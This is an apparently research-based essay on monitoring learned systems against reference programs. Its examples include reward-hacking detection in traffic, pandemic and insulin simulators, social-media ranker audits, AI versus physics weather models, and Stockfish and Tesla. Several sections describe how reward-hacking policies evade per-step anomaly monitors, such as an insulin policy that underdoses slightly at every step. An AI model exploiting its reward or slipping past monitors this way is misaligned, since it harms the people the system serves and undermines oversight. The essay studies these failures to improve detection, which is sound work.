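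Pan and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

| Subtask | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
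|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, misweighted reward | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one subtask. The scores also depend on so few policies that one more could have changed them a good deal. The pandemic subtask has six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so a score of 45.2% means the detector ordered 19 of them correctly. The bottleneck subtask has only three acceptable policies, so each appears in a third of the pairs.

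In the pandemic subtask, the mean did badly and the range did well, possibly because of timing. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, so the two may have disagreed strongly for a few days and agreed for most of the 200 steps. A mean would dilute those few days. An engineer who doesn't know how a policy is exploiting its reward can't know which summary to use.

A hand-written reference could replace the trusted network. The traffic simulator already contains one, the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of equations for how people follow the car ahead. Nobody trained it on the proxy, so it has no tendency to stop on slip roads to raise average speed. But the equations give a single acceleration for each situation, while the network being checked spreads its probability over a continuous range of accelerations. Both distances would therefore be at their maximum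 at every step, so the comparator would have to measure the difference in acceleration instead.

### A lower true reward than the base policy

Pan and colleagues needed a person to say which policies were problematic. The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues replaces that judgement with a threshold, the true reward of the base policy. A monitor can't measure the true reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues derived a lower limit on it from quantities that are easier to obtain.

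The first quantity is g, the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. The second is r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. The third measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Write μ(s, a) for the share of time that the new policy spends in situation s taking action a, with later steps counting for less, and μ₀(s, a) for the same share under the base policy. These shares are the policies' occupancy measures, and the chi-squared divergence between them is

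χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a)

Write G for the gain in true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

The true reward is sure to improve if the proxy improves by more than a penalty. The penalty grows as the new policy's behaviour moves away from the base policy's, and shrinks as the correlation gets stronger.

Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some unusual group of situations and the new policy spends 10% there, while the two behave alike both inside and outside that group. Then χ² is 0.09²/0.01 + 0.09²/0.99, or 0.82. With r at 0.8, the penalty is 0.54. If the proxy has risen by 0.7 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least 0.2. If the proxy has risen by only 0.5, the lower bound is −0.05, so the new policy may be slightly worse. As long as r is right, a positive lower bound rules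 out reward hacking, but a negative one is inconclusive.

The bound holds only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy has no chance of doing. This matters for hand-written references. A dosing formula, for example, prescribes exactly one dose in each situation, so there is no guarantee for a policy that ever chooses another dose. A second version of the bound counts only situations, not actions, and avoids this problem when the rewards depend only on the situation, such as the patient's glucose.

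All five base policies that Laidlaw and colleagues used were trained, rather than run directly as hand-written code. For traffic and insulin, they trained networks to imitate data generated by the Intelligent Driver Model and a PID controller, respectively. They explain that engineers often obtain base policies by imitation in practice. The pandemic network imitates a mixture of hand-specified strategies and ones that governments really used. The other two are a language model trained on example answers and, for a small grid world, a policy trained on the true reward that takes a random action 10% of the time. Their results are therefore evidence about learned copies of hand-written rules for traffic and insulin, and partly for the pandemic.

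They used the bound to design a training method, which trains the policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. An action-based penalty compares the probabilities of the next action, while an occupancy-based penalty compares how often the policies visit each state. They measured each kind of departure with both χ² and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL is standard in training chatbots and penalizes very unusual behaviour less than χ² does. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

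| | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Action-based penalty, KL | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Action-based penalty, χ² | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Occupancy-based penalty, KL | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Occupancy-based penalty, χ² | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, both policies did far worse than the base policy, which is reward hacking by definition. In traffic, either kind of penalty prevented this and produced a policy about twice as good as the base policy. In glucose control, only the occupancy-based penalties improved on the base policy, closing more than four-fifths of the gap between it and a policy trained on the true reward.

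The figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by looking at the true reward. Designers who can't see the true reward could easily choose too weak a penalty. In traffic, cutting the strength of the action-based χ² penalty by 60% reduced the result from −1.29 to −50.84. Cutting the occupancy-based one by 75% reduced it from −1.15 to −54.35.

### Similar actions that lead to different places

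The glucose results arise because a policy can choose nearly the same dose as the base policy at every step and still produce very different glucose levels. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, the proxy penalizes insulin use, so the policy's doses are typically slightly lower than the base policy's, yet the patient's glucose is usually far outside the healthy range.

If a policy gives the simulated patient adult#001 too little insulin by 0.02 units at each of the day's 288 readings, no comparator with a sensible tolerance will flag any single dose, but the shortfall over the day is 5.76 units. At about 36 mg/dL per unit, the missing insulin would have lowered this patient's glucose by about 206 mg/dL in total.

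Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the problem extends to a broad family of distances between action probabilities, including both of the ones Pan and colleagues used. They construct a task in which a policy scores higher than the base policy on the proxy reward, even after the penalty is subtracted, but earns less true reward. A simplified version has a good state and a bad state that the policy can't leave once it enters. At each step in the good state, the base policy has a 1% chance of taking the action that leads to the bad state, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The Hellinger distance between the two policies is 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but after 100 steps the base policy is still in the good state 37% of the time and the new policy 13%.

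A monitor for misalignment therefore has to compare whole trajectories, the sequences of states that each policy passes through. Pan and colleagues' detectors instead compared the policies' actions in states that the unknown policy had reached. If an insulin policy has let glucose climb to 300 mg/dL, a trusted policy may well choose the same next dose, and the detector then misses that the trusted policy would never have let glucose get that high.

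Shadow mode isn't enough to get the reference's trajectory, because the reference has to act. Engineers can run the reference in a simulator, use records from before the learned system's release, or leave a randomly chosen group of patients or users on the reference.

The comparison may also need a learned component. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate how much more often each occurs under the new policy. An engineer who cares about a single quantity doesn't need such a network. A histogram of glucose for each policy would reveal the insulin problem.

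For some systems, such as chatbots trained on single replies, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy, because each conversation has only one step and the reply doesn't lead to a further state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as designers train language models over long conversations and with tools.

### Training for the least favourable reward

Someone who wants to use the bound has to know r, and calculating r requires the true reward. The proxy may also correlate equally well with many different rewards, any of which could be the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, took the second problem as their starting point. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In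 the notation above, the gain in that worst case is

r g − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²)

With the earlier figures (r = 0.8, χ² = 0.82 and g = 0.7), this gives 0.22, slightly better than the 0.2 from the first bound. The worst case has no limit if the policy visits situations the base policy never visits, because the correlation does not restrict the reward there.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with the occupancy-based one of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also tested the older method with much longer training of its second network, which tells the two policies apart. The table gives the worst-case gain in standard deviations, excluding situations that the base policy never visited. It also gives the true reward in each simulator's own units, with glucose in thousands.

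| | Traffic, worst case | Traffic, true | Pandemic, worst case | Pandemic, true | Glucose, worst case | Glucose, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | −1,004 | 0 | −12.0 | 0 | −79.7 |
| Older method | −19,600 | −666 | −5,310,000 | −12.8 | −27.5 | −49.7 |
| Older method, longer training of the second network | −13,500 | −799 | −4,460,000 | −11.1 | −8.8 | −48.3 |
| Worst-case training | −268 | −750 | −63 | −11.0 | −1.7 | −48.2 |

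Worst-case training greatly improved worst-case performance. On the true reward, it did about as well as the best alternative in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but worse than the original method in the traffic task. The original method did slightly worse than the base policy in the pandemic task, so it failed to prevent reward hacking there.

The first row is all zeros because the base policy's gain over itself is zero under any reward. A policy with a negative worst-case gain could therefore be worse than the base policy. All the trained policies have a negative worst-case gain, including the ones trained to maximise it, so they score below the unchanged base policy on that criterion.

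The least favourable reward may be absurd, for example one that punishes a car for driving at an ordinary speed. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance to the car ahead. Under the worst weights for the proxy's own features, the policy gained 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they repeated the test with the features of the true reward, which include commute time and political cost, the policy lost 0.12 and 0.17. So the guarantee did not extend to features the designers had left out of the proxy, and such omissions are the usual way for a proxy to be wrong.

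The choice of r remains a weak point. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best worst case, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. A poor choice can cause the problem the method is meant to prevent. In glucose control, six of the nine values they tried produced a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

They suggest estimating r from a sample where experts have supplied the true reward, and using the lower end of the estimated range to be safe. With 100 independent labelled samples and a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% range would be about 0.72 to 0.86. That is precise enough to be useful, but experts still have to supply the true reward for all 100 samples.

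### A chronological feed as the reference

Recommender systems allow a more direct test because their hand-written reference is easy to run. A social network's learned ranker predicts which posts a user will react to and shows those first. The reference shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. The rule is easy to understand, and nobody has tuned it to hold people's attention. The rule still has biases, but they are easy to predict. For example, an account that posts 50 times a day gets 50 times as many places in the feed as one that posts once.

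In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the learned ranker on Twitter (now X) with a chronological feed. The ranker at the time combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then answered questions about all of the tweets in random order.

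This is the usual comparison of two programs on one input. Both feeds belonged to the same person at the same moment, so differences between people can't explain the results. The researchers measured each effect in standard deviations of the same rating in the chronological feed. The ranker's tweets expressed more anger (0.47), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). They were more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24). After reading them, users felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Ratings of the tweets' content by the language model GPT-4 led to similar conclusions.

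The audit covers one screen of tweets per user at a time, so it has the same limitation as a step-by-step comparison of insulin doses. It can't show what happens to people who use one feed for months.

### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) had both programs serve feeds to real users. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The 4,965 people who finished the study answered questions about politics and their use of X. Before the experiment, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one that switched the ranker on for some chronological-feed users and one that switched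 it off for some algorithmic-feed users.

Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed made people use X more than similar users who did not switch, by 0.14 standard deviations on a combined measure. Their policy priorities became more conservative (by 0.11 standard deviations), and their views on the war in Ukraine moved towards the Kremlin's (by 0.12). They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and feelings towards the two parties did not change measurably.

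Switching the ranker off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The group in that experiment was about three times as large, so a small sample doesn't explain the missing effect. In an earlier experiment during the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. This changed what users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but their political attitudes again stayed the same.

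Gauthier and colleagues think a change in whom people follow explains this. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts, and people keep following such accounts after they switch the ranker off. The chronological feed then shows posts from accounts that the ranker had suggested, so the learned system has changed the chronological rule's input even though the rule is the same. The baseline in Milli and colleagues' audit has the same flaw, so their figures may understate the ranker's effect.

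That explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two experiments involved different kinds of people. Most people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they may react to a ranker more strongly than others. Random assignment makes each experiment reliable, but it doesn't make the two groups alike. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed most of the time or always, so the effect of full compliance may be somewhat larger than these figures.

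The best baseline would be a group that had never used the ranker. Twitter came close to this when it introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016 and left a random group of users on the chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, in a study published in 2022. Gauthier and colleagues cite the ranker from that period as already favouring right-wing content, years before Elon Musk bought the company. Even this control group was not fully isolated from the ranker, because its members read posts by people who were reacting to it.

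The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated predictions about people from their personal data. A chronological feed is one way to comply. The law keeps a simple reference running on platforms that might otherwise have removed it, which is useful for audits like Milli and colleagues'. But it doesn't create a control group, because users choose the option themselves. Comparing them with everyone else would confuse the effect of the feed with differences between the people who choose it and those who don't.

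### From a difference to a judgement

These comparisons show what the ranker changed, but not whether the change is bad. Some large differences from a baseline are improvements. Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to play an aeroplane game with a proxy that rewarded survival and discouraged shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. The larger networks shot less and survived longer than the smaller ones, and they also scored higher. A detector that used a small network as its trusted policy might have flagged them despite their higher scores.

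Judging whether the ranker is misaligned requires a measure of value that comes from neither the ranker nor the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues used the simplest one and asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each of those in the survey. For political tweets, the ranker's choices scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranker. The ranker therefore increased the proxy, time spent, while choosing political tweets that users said they wanted less. This is much better evidence of a wrong objective than the extra anger alone, because people might have wanted angry tweets.

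The political shift on X is harder to judge. People would disagree about whether a move toward more conservative views is welcome, and a platform that wanted more engagement got it. Gauthier and colleagues found that neither switch had a significant effect on participants' reported life satisfaction. Their study is strong evidence that the ranker influences opinions, but it does not establish that this influence goes against what the designers or users want.

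The conclusion can depend on which measure researchers choose, so they should choose it before they see the differences. Both teams registered their plans in advance. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranker's tweets would make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that a company keeps the algorithm that brings people back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. Without the written prediction, the researchers could easily have presented either the happiness or the negative emotions as the result that mattered.

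Users' stated preferences are also only a proxy. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the tweets each user rated highest. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the ranker's feed, but it may also have shown people more of the views they already held. Users can say whether they like a tweet, but they can't easily judge how a year of such tweets would affect them or the people they argue with. A platform that trained its ranker on these ratings would still need both the chronological feed for comparison and a measure of value other than the ratings.

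## When the learned system is better than its reference

A reference used to catch wrong answers becomes less useful as the learned system improves, although a chronological feed remains a useful baseline however good the ranker becomes. In the earlier example, a network wrong on 1% of inputs was at fault in about 8% of its disagreements with a reference wrong on 10%. If engineers cut the network's error rate to 0.1%, that share falls to 0.9%, but the disagreement rate falls only from 10.8% to 10.1%.

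An operator who reads 20 flags a day would then find a mistake by the network every five or six days. Someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99% of the time, so operators have little reason to keep reading. Engineers also have to run and update the reference program, even though it is the one at fault in nearly every flagged case.

### A learned model beside a physics model

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of its motion step by step. One of the best is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Since 25 February 2025, ECMWF has also run the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network trained on decades of past weather. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% and used about 1,000 times less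 energy per forecast. On 1 July 2025, according to its announcement that day, ECMWF added a learned ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows how likely each outcome is.

ECMWF issues both sets of forecasts to users rather than running the IFS merely as a check. Forecasters can also compare both models with the actual weather within days and measure which is better at what. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the learned model's errors are typically 5–15% smaller for most quantities several days ahead. The learned model also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but it makes the storms too weak, so the IFS is generally better at predicting their intensity.

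The evidence on near-surface wind is mixed. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two ensembles at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. The IFS was substantially better at every forecast length, although applying a statistical correction to both ensembles removed much of the gap. ECMWF's advisory committee, however, noted that AIFS forecast wind better over Europe, especially over flat country. Terrain may explain part of the difference, since AIFS uses a coarser grid, with a spacing of about 30 km compared with 9 km for the IFS.

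*AIFS ENS becomes operational*, by Lang and Magnusson, describes two events in April 2025 that show why a forecaster can't trust just one model. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in a day on the southern Alps, both the learned AIFS ensemble and the physics-based IFS ensemble predicted too little, and AIFS was further off. Two weeks later, the IFS underestimated a heatwave in France even one day ahead, and AIFS came closer. A comparator that treated the IFS as correct would have flagged the more accurate AIFS forecast of the heatwave.

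ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Its spring 2026 newsletter describes the aim as combining the two approaches, not replacing physics-based modelling. Even so, learned models are taking on more of the forecasting. In December 2026, ECMWF introduced experimental learned forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). A paper of the same name by the model's developers reports that it matches the IFS in weeks two to six and uses about 200 times less energy per forecast.

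### Record-breaking weather

Rare events contribute so little to averages that averages reveal little about them. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; preprint August 2025) therefore tested the models only on record-breaking events.

They used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. A heat record is a temperature higher than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, roughly the learned models' training period. Over land in 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells, so these are not all separate events.

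Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast. Across all the data, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most forecast lengths, and all three learned models predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as though their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They also predicted too few records. The results for 2018 were similar.

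The learned models' predictions of records were correlated, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models tend to err on the same events. That conclusion needs more support, because any two models that often predict records correctly will produce correlated predictions, even if their errors are unrelated.

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was unfair. The three learned models had been trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 °C or 40 °C, and the record is 39 °C. A model trained this way predicts 37 °C, so it never predicts a record, although one occurs half the time. A single physics run predicts either 34 °C or 40 °C, so over many such days it predicts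 about the right number of records.

That explains the missing records better than it explains the larger errors. In the example, the average is 3 °C off whenever the record is broken. A single run that gives 34 or 40 at random is right half the time and 6 °C off the other half, which is a root-mean-square error of 4.2 °C. HRES therefore probably had another advantage on the records, perhaps its finer grid.

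Wessel and colleagues then compared two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble by scoring their temperature forecasts over land for 2022. They also scored the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical correction. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if it didn't.

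| | IFS | IFS, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Heat records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Heat records observed for each one predicted | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

These scores use the IFS's own estimates of the weather as the truth. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, both learned ensembles again scored better than the IFS on records, by 7% to 19%. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the IFS was better at predicting three days ahead whether a record would fall. The two gridded datasets also differ on which heat records were set in 2022. One contains 795,818 and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both.

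Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic learned models to share the weakness they found, because those models train on the same history. For heat, the station results are good evidence that this expectation was wrong in practice. Wessel and colleagues covered only one year and one variable, so Zhang's finding for cold and wind records still stands for the older models and is untested for the newer ones. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

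### Why a worse model can be the better check

A reference that is worse on average may still be very useful on rare inputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 forecasts concern unusual conditions. The learned system is wrong on 1% of ordinary forecasts and 50% of unusual ones, and the reference on 5% and 10%. Overall, the reference is wrong more than three times as often. If the errors are independent within each group, the expected results are:

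| | 9,900 ordinary forecasts | 100 unusual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Only the learned system wrong | 94 | 45 |
| Only the reference wrong | 490 | 5 |
| Disagreements where the learned system is at fault | 16% | 90% |

A physics model could be expected to show this pattern because its equations for how air and heat move hold at temperatures nobody has recorded, whereas a network has to extrapolate from the weather it was trained on.

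The reference can be useful even if it is less accurate than the learned system on the unusual inputs too. If it were wrong on 60% of them, and its errors were independent of the learned system's, it would still expose 20 of the learned system's 50 errors, but it would also raise 30 false flags. Forecasters might accept that many false flags in return for a warning about a deadly heatwave.

But we can't tell which program is right just from the fact that an input is unusual. In July 2022 London broke its temperature record. Wessel and colleagues found that 36 and 12 hours beforehand, every forecast in the physics-based IFS ensemble was too cool, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. A forecaster who used the physics model to correct the learned ones would have weakened a correct warning.

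### Errors in the starting state

The learned and physics-based forecasts are also not fully independent. Both start from the same analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that ECMWF produces by combining observations with a short IFS forecast. AIFS was trained on ERA5 and past analyses, which also came from versions of the IFS. According to ECMWF's specification, the second version of the learned ensemble was not trained directly on any observations. An error in the analysis therefore affects both forecasts, much as a faulty glucose sensor affects both insulin programs.

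The May 2026 upgrade showed how closely learned models depend on the analysis. In *Farewell to the external AI models*, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) ran several learned models from the old and new analyses over the same two months. The upgrade improved the IFS itself and hardly changed the results of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, which were trained only on ERA5. But it worsened the results of GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS, whose final training stage used more recent IFS analyses. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%.

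ECMWF stopped running the outside models and retrained AIFS with five months of trial data from the new version. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in Arctic temperature, measured against the analysis, were still up to 30% higher than before the upgrade. Measured against observations, the learned ensemble was still generally better than the IFS in that region. Anyone who scores both models against an IFS analysis is therefore using a reference that depends on one of them.

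The dependence is weakening in newer systems. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that adds hourly satellite images to its inputs and learns to predict weather station readings. The team made these changes partly because any bias in the analysis carries over into the forecasts. The model still takes two analyses as input.

ECMWF began running a prototype on live data in 2026. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), it learns and forecasts from observations alone, without an analysis or ERA5. So far it uses only some of the available observations, and it takes them from the same processing system that supplies the IFS, so a faulty satellite instrument could still cause errors in both the prototype and the IFS. AIFS, the learned model in regular service, still starts from the IFS analysis.

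This link also gives ECMWF a reason to maintain the physics model. AIFS cannot run without an analysis, so ECMWF would need the IFS even if nobody read its forecasts. If forecasting directly from observations succeeds, agreement between the two kinds of model will be stronger evidence, but ECMWF will lose one of its strongest reasons to pay for the physics model.

### Stockfish removes its hand-written evaluation

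Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible moves and scores each resulting position. Its original scoring function combined chess concepts chosen and tuned by people. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to do the same job and kept the original function.

Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation function in the summer of 2023. The project's wiki, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, gives August, but a build dated 11 July 2023 already includes the change. By then the old function was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, so the version with the network would score about 81% of the points in a match between them.

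According to the developers' message, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, they removed the function because it no longer mattered for playing strength but made up roughly a quarter of the code. They had hoped it would lead to new inputs for the network or the search, but it hadn't. Its one remaining use was to score nearly decided positions quickly.

The reference had also become weaker before developers removed it. In *Stockfish classical going downhill now* (2020), a discussion among chess programmers, a participant explained that the network's better scores allowed a narrower search, which suited the hand-written function less well. The program could therefore play worse with the hand-written function even if the function's rules stayed the same, because developers were tuning the rest of the program for the network.

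Some users objected to the removal. One argued in *Bad idea of the community* that comparing the two scores had helped people understand the network. The old function had about a dozen factors that a player could recognise and switch on or off. Another participant in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023) answered that the old function was a lot of code to maintain and that the decision was a judgement call.

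The developers' decision was reasonable for their purpose. They can measure playing strength directly, because the rules of chess determine who won, so they don't need a reference to notice a weaker program. When they removed the last hand-written evaluation, a simpler one, in February 2024, they tested the change in more than 85,000 fast games, according to the message Blass quotes in *misleading comments about simple evaluation in stockfish*. They gave up an explanation in human terms. Anyone who wants one can still run an old release beside the new one, though that comparison will become less informative as the network changes.

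### Tesla replaces its hand-written driving code

Tesla's change was harder to judge from outside. Version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software reached the first customers in January 2024 (CleanTechnica, *Tesla FSD Version 12*, 2024). The release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, say that one network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for city driving. Tesla kept the hand-written commands for motorways until the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

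According to Carlist's *Tesla Releases Latest Version of Full Self-Driving Beta Software To Employees*, Tesla's stated reason was that the new design lets cars learn to drive from camera images. This is a plausible advantage, since nobody can write a rule for every junction, but it isn't evidence that the network was safer.

While both programs existed, engineers could give them the same scene and compare the paths they chose. If the hand-written planner stopped and the network didn't, engineers could look up the rule that made the planner stop. Tesla's public accounts of shadow mode describe comparisons with drivers, radar and older networks, so it is unclear how much the company used the hand-written planner this way.

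Driving also lacks a clear result like that of a chess game, because a supervising driver often intervenes before anyone finds out what the car would have done. Fortune cites reports collected from drivers, in which the distance between critical interventions in city driving rose from 21 to 40 miles. Some of the older data on motorway driving came from software that still used hand-written commands. A trend that spans the switch from that software mixes improvement in the network with the effect of replacing the old program. Running both programs on the same recorded drives would have separated the two effects, at least until their choices led the car to different places.

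### Keeping a weaker reference useful

A team may be able to improve the reference with little work. The statistical correction that Wessel and colleagues applied to the IFS uses only two short formulas. One adjusts the ensemble's average for past bias and the season, and the other adjusts its spread. The correction cut the share of heat records that the whole ensemble missed from about two-fifths to 9–16%. The formulas are readable, but their coefficients come from data, so the corrected reference is partly learned. It also predicted too many records, which would add false flags.

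Another option is to compare the two systems only where tests have shown the reference to be reliable. In the example with 10,000 forecasts, a comparator limited to the 100 unusual ones would produce 50 flags instead of 634, and the learned system would be wrong in 90% of them instead of 22%. ECMWF's forecasters could use the IFS this way to check forecasts of tropical cyclone strength.

The objection is that the learned system then goes unchecked everywhere else. In the example, 94 of the 139 errors the full comparison could have exposed fall outside the restricted set. Engineers also have to define the set by something they know in advance, such as whether either model predicts a record, because they can't select forecasts by what happened later. And the evidence can go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues' study made record heat look like an obvious place to rely on the physics model,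 but fourteen months after their preprint, Wessel and colleagues showed that newer learned models were better there.

A comparator can also be set to flag only large disagreements. Suppose the reference's temperature errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C and the network's 1 °C, and both are independent and normally distributed. A tolerance of 3 °C would flag 18% of forecasts, far too many to read. A tolerance of 8 °C would flag only about 3 in 10,000. If the network broke down and gave a temperature 12 °C too high, the comparator would still catch it about 98% of the time. Real errors include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so there would be somewhat more false flags.

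A wide tolerance misses small faults that add up. Lang and Magnusson report that the first learned ensemble produced false traces of rain or snow in dry regions, typically less than 0.1 mm every six hours. No sensible tolerance would flag 0.1 mm, but over a 15-day forecast it could amount to 6 mm in a desert. ECMWF has since built physical limits into the ensemble, such as preventing negative rainfall, and Clare and colleagues report that this reduced the false traces. Such limits improve the forecast but can also hide signs of a fault. If a later version of the network produces negative values more often, engineers will see this only if they log the values before the limit applies.

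The last method is to watch for changes in the pattern of disagreement. When most disagreements come from errors in the reference and nobody edits it, those errors should keep roughly the same pattern, perhaps too cool in one region and too dry in another. A new pattern is worth investigating even if the total number of flags stays the same. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found a change of this kind when they started GraphCast from the new analysis. Its average bias over the northern hemisphere hardly changed, but a map showed that its forecasts had become colder and less accurate over north-eastern Europe and Russia.

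Many harmless things can also change the pattern, such as an unusual season or an improvement in the network. An upgrade to the reference resets the pattern altogether, and ECMWF upgraded both of its systems on the same day. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues could identify the cause because they had already run the same learned models from both analyses, which takes planning and extra computing. The method also cannot reveal a fault that was there from the start, such as a wrong objective, and neither can a comparison with recorded outputs.

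## Tasks that no conventional program can do

Weather forecasting and chess had good conventional programs long before anyone trained a network for them, but no such program has ever existed for many of the tasks people now give to language models. Nobody can write explicit rules that produce a tactful letter of complaint, sound advice on a career change or a week's work on a software project, so engineers have no reference implementation to run beside the model on these tasks.

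Even if somebody wrote such a program, comparing outputs would not help much. Two good letters may not have a sentence in common, so a comparator looking for differences would flag every pair. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), language models are hard to test partly because an input can have many valid responses, a small change of context can alter the output, and the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. The people who label the answers may also disagree about which are correct.

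They may also disagree about the task itself. One person who asks about leaving a job wants encouragement and another wants to hear the risks, so an adviser trained to please the first would fail the second. Nobody has a formula for good advice, whereas in the insulin task, researchers who cared about health and researchers who cared about cost could each write their aim as a formula.

### One report, part by part

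Suppose a town council asks an AI agent for a 20-page report on whether to lower the speed limit on residential streets from 30 to 20 mph. An agent is a language model that can use tools, and this one can search the web, open documents and run calculations. It works for several hours and recommends the lower limit. A conventional program can check parts of this work.

| Part of the task | What a program can check | What it can't check |
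|---|---|---|
| Sources | Each cited document exists and contains the quoted words | Whether the quotation is fair, and whether the agent ignored better studies |
| Figures | Percentages and totals follow from the cited tables | Whether those were the right numbers to compare |
| Form | Length, required headings, working links | Whether a councillor could follow the argument |
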